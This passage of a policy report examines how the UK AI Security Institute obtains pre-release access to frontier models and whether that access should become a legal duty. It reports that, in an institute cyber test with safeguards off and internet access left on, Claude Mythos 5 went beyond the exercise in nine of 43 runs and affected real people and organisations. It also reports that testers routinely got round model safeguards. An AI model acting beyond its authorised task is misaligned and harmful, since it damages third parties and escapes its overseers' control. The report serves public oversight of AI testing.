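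The upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, received the most public scrutiny. The British and American institutes each tested it before release and published results in November, the first time they had done so for the same model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these as "separate but complementary tests". They covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards, though for biology the institutes published only the American results. The testers found that the model was better than any other they had tried at software engineering tasks that could speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, as they could with the five public models in May.

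By then the US government was also getting access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered the American institute early access to the company's next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before deployment. Clegg's preference for dealing with the Americans had not stopped Britain from getting access, at least from Anthropic.

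The three tests show that by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic could give the institute access to models before release, which they had not done in April. It is much less clear whether the testing made any model safer, because the institute often withholds its results and any information about how companies responded, citing security and intellectual property. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Anthropic had the two institutes' findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but outsiders cannot tell whether the findings led it to change anything.

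## Has voluntary access held since 2025, and should it become a legal duty?

Voluntary access has mostly held since 2025, but it has broken down publicly at least twice. In 2025 Google gave the institute one of its leading models only after releasing it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate such companies by law, but Britain still has no law requiring them to share a model.

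### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only leading lab known to have given the institute early access. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, at first as an "experimental" version, before giving the model to the institute. It published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks after the release.

That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

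Both sides could be right about the testing, because Google's reply confirmed that it happened but not that it happened before the release. The Seoul text also helps Google a little. It committed companies to be open about their models' risks and about how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing them, but it did not promise any government access to a model before release. The parliamentarians therefore had a better case on the late paperwork than on the late access. They were right to ask Google to define "deployment", because if an experimental version that the public can use doesn't count as deployed, a company can release a model first and still describe later tests as pre-deployment.

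The other two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, did better that year. They gave British and American government researchers access to their models, and CyberScoop reported that the researchers found a range of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the institute itself referred to "deep system access" in its account of the work, so the companies evidently gave the researchers more access than customers get.

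### Claude Mythos

Access became more valuable in 2026, when Anthropic began withholding its strongest model for cybersecurity from the public. In April it sent a preview of Claude Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On 9 June it gave the next version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with more safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous subjects, a weaker model answers instead.

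The institute tested Mythos 5 and published a report on 4 August. Anthropic confirmed the tests and described them in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had set the model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

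A tester with only the public model would probably have missed this, because Fable 5's safeguards are meant to interrupt that kind of work. The institute bears some responsibility for the incident, because it had deliberately enabled internet access, as it then did for all its cyber tests. It has since stopped doing so. On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute each published a further investigation of what the model had done. Voluntary access was now producing much more that outsiders could read than in 2024, when the institute usually kept its findings and the companies' responses private.

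Access was also easy to interrupt. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the White House ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order to the models' importance to American national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that this frustrated businesses that used them. Washington later restored access, but an order worded that way would have shut out the institute's British staff too.

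### The White House request

At the start of September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and did not give it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, although the company had also released Claude 3 in March 2024 without letting the institute test it first. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. In the same week the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI puts in its "critical" category for cyber capability.

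On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

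A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and officials want to fix those flaws before anyone else has the model. The official added that these were American companies and that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it.

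The security argument is a reasonable ground for delaying a wide release, but a weaker one for keeping a model from a few dozen testers in an allied government, who normally work through the company's own servers and never hold a copy. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already objected to American limits on foreign access that summer, arguing that holding a model back just before release does not slow development at the frontier.

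Anthropic appears to have complied. It had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible, and it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI's position is less clear because it declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test these models, but neither company confirmed this.

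Mythos 5.1 was the most serious loss. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are again one model with different safeguards, and that the Mythos version supports work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Those are two of the subjects the institute most wants to test. It could not have measured what the model could do without its safeguards if it had only a customer's access to the public Fable 5.1.

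On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

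The request and its reversal were reported 17 days apart, but the institute went without Mythos 5.1 for between five and six weeks because Anthropic had withheld it since its launch. By then, three newer models were already out, and the institute's most thorough tests take several weeks. The reversal left the companies free to choose whether to share their models, as before.

In April 2024, the companies mostly decided for themselves whether to share their models, and British officials could try to change their minds. Meta preferred to deal with the American institute, but nobody in Washington had told it to. In 2026, a lab willing to share a model might still withhold it because its own government had asked it to. British ministers then had to negotiate with the White House, which had other reasons to control the technology. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier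 AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that people in Britain were worried that Washington alone would review frontier models.

### Would a legal duty help?

On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the official case for a duty in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will give access to models before release, disclose an incident, or act when public testers think a model is less safe than the company does. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no statutory power to obtain a model and no power to stop a release.

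A law could fix cases like Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and no foreign government is known to have obstructed it. A rule that gave the institute a fixed number of weeks with each new model, and that counted an "experimental" public version as a release, would have settled the matter and prevented the argument over what Google had promised.

However, a law might damage the goodwill on which the institute's best work depends. Companies helped the researchers who found new vulnerabilities in 2025, and Mythos 5 arrived with its cyber safeguards off. A company that shares a model only because it must could supply the minimum and send every question to its lawyers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that the institute was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Parliament could reduce this risk by making a basic level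 of access compulsory and leaving deeper cooperation voluntary. Companies would still have reason to want skilled testers to find their flaws before criminals do.

Clegg's 2024 objection to duplicated testing is also fair. By May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain could avoid repeating some of that work by accepting American results, but it would need to know what the Americans had tested. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

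The hardest problem with a legal duty is that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give companies a reason to comply, but some might launch in Britain late or not at all. The condition also would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain.

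A British law would also have helped more in one of the two American interventions of 2026 than in the other. In June the White House issued a directive, and an American company is unlikely to defy its own government to satisfy a British testing body. In September the White House reportedly made a request, which a company with a legal duty to Britain would have had a strong reason to resist. A legal duty would therefore protect the institute's access fairly well against reluctant companies but much less well against the US government.

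Some of this points towards an institute that relies less on early access. It needs nobody's permission to test models that are already public, as it did for its first published results and for the recent Chinese open models. It can also study safeguards, persuasion and the social effects of AI without an unreleased model. An institute that does plenty of useful work this way has less to lose when a company or a president cuts off access, and it can be blunter about what it finds.

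But this would not replace early access for testing the most dangerous abilities. Tests after release come too late for a model with public weights, and they reveal little about a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. It is probably sensible to build up the independent work while seeking a legal minimum, since that work would make the institute less vulnerable if the legal minimum takes years.

### The promised bill

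Legislation has already taken more than two years. Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. When the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech that July, it said only that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, and it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding within about a year. By the summer of 2025 the government had delayed the bill by at least another year, in favour of a broader one.

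Its public position had softened too. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to the UK Parliament record. A medical regulator, for instance, would oversee AI in medicine. This approach is sensible for a diagnostic tool, but it does little about a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the danger arises before any particular regulator has a product to examine.

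Pressure to legislate grew during 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker called for AI principles with the force of law and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, though such bills rarely become law without government support. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

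Narayan prepared to argue in a speech on 12 October that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected him to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure, such as water companies, report security breaches involving AI. But the amendments would not require labs to show the institute anything.

In the institute's letter to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies already use AI to build their next models. The government published the letter the next day at Burnham's request, as he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. A lab can use a model for its own research well before selling it, so a duty that begins shortly before public release would miss this period, when losing control of a model may matter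 most. The Commons committee had listed weak controls on internal use among its ten gaps, and a bill drafted around the promises of 2023 would not close that gap.

Burnham took the warning seriously, telling MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and calling for an international agreement that people must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for that agreement, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the government pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for purposes that include testing frontier models and defending public services against cyberattacks.

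In the announcement, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards, and offered them its help with independent evaluations. He did not announce any duty to hand over a model. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman. Three years after Sunak's meeting in Downing Street, a prime minister was again asking much the same people for cooperation.

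Burnham's main plan is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. An agreement that included the United States could commit it to giving allied testers access, which a British law cannot do. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so that would be difficult to ask for. However, his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.
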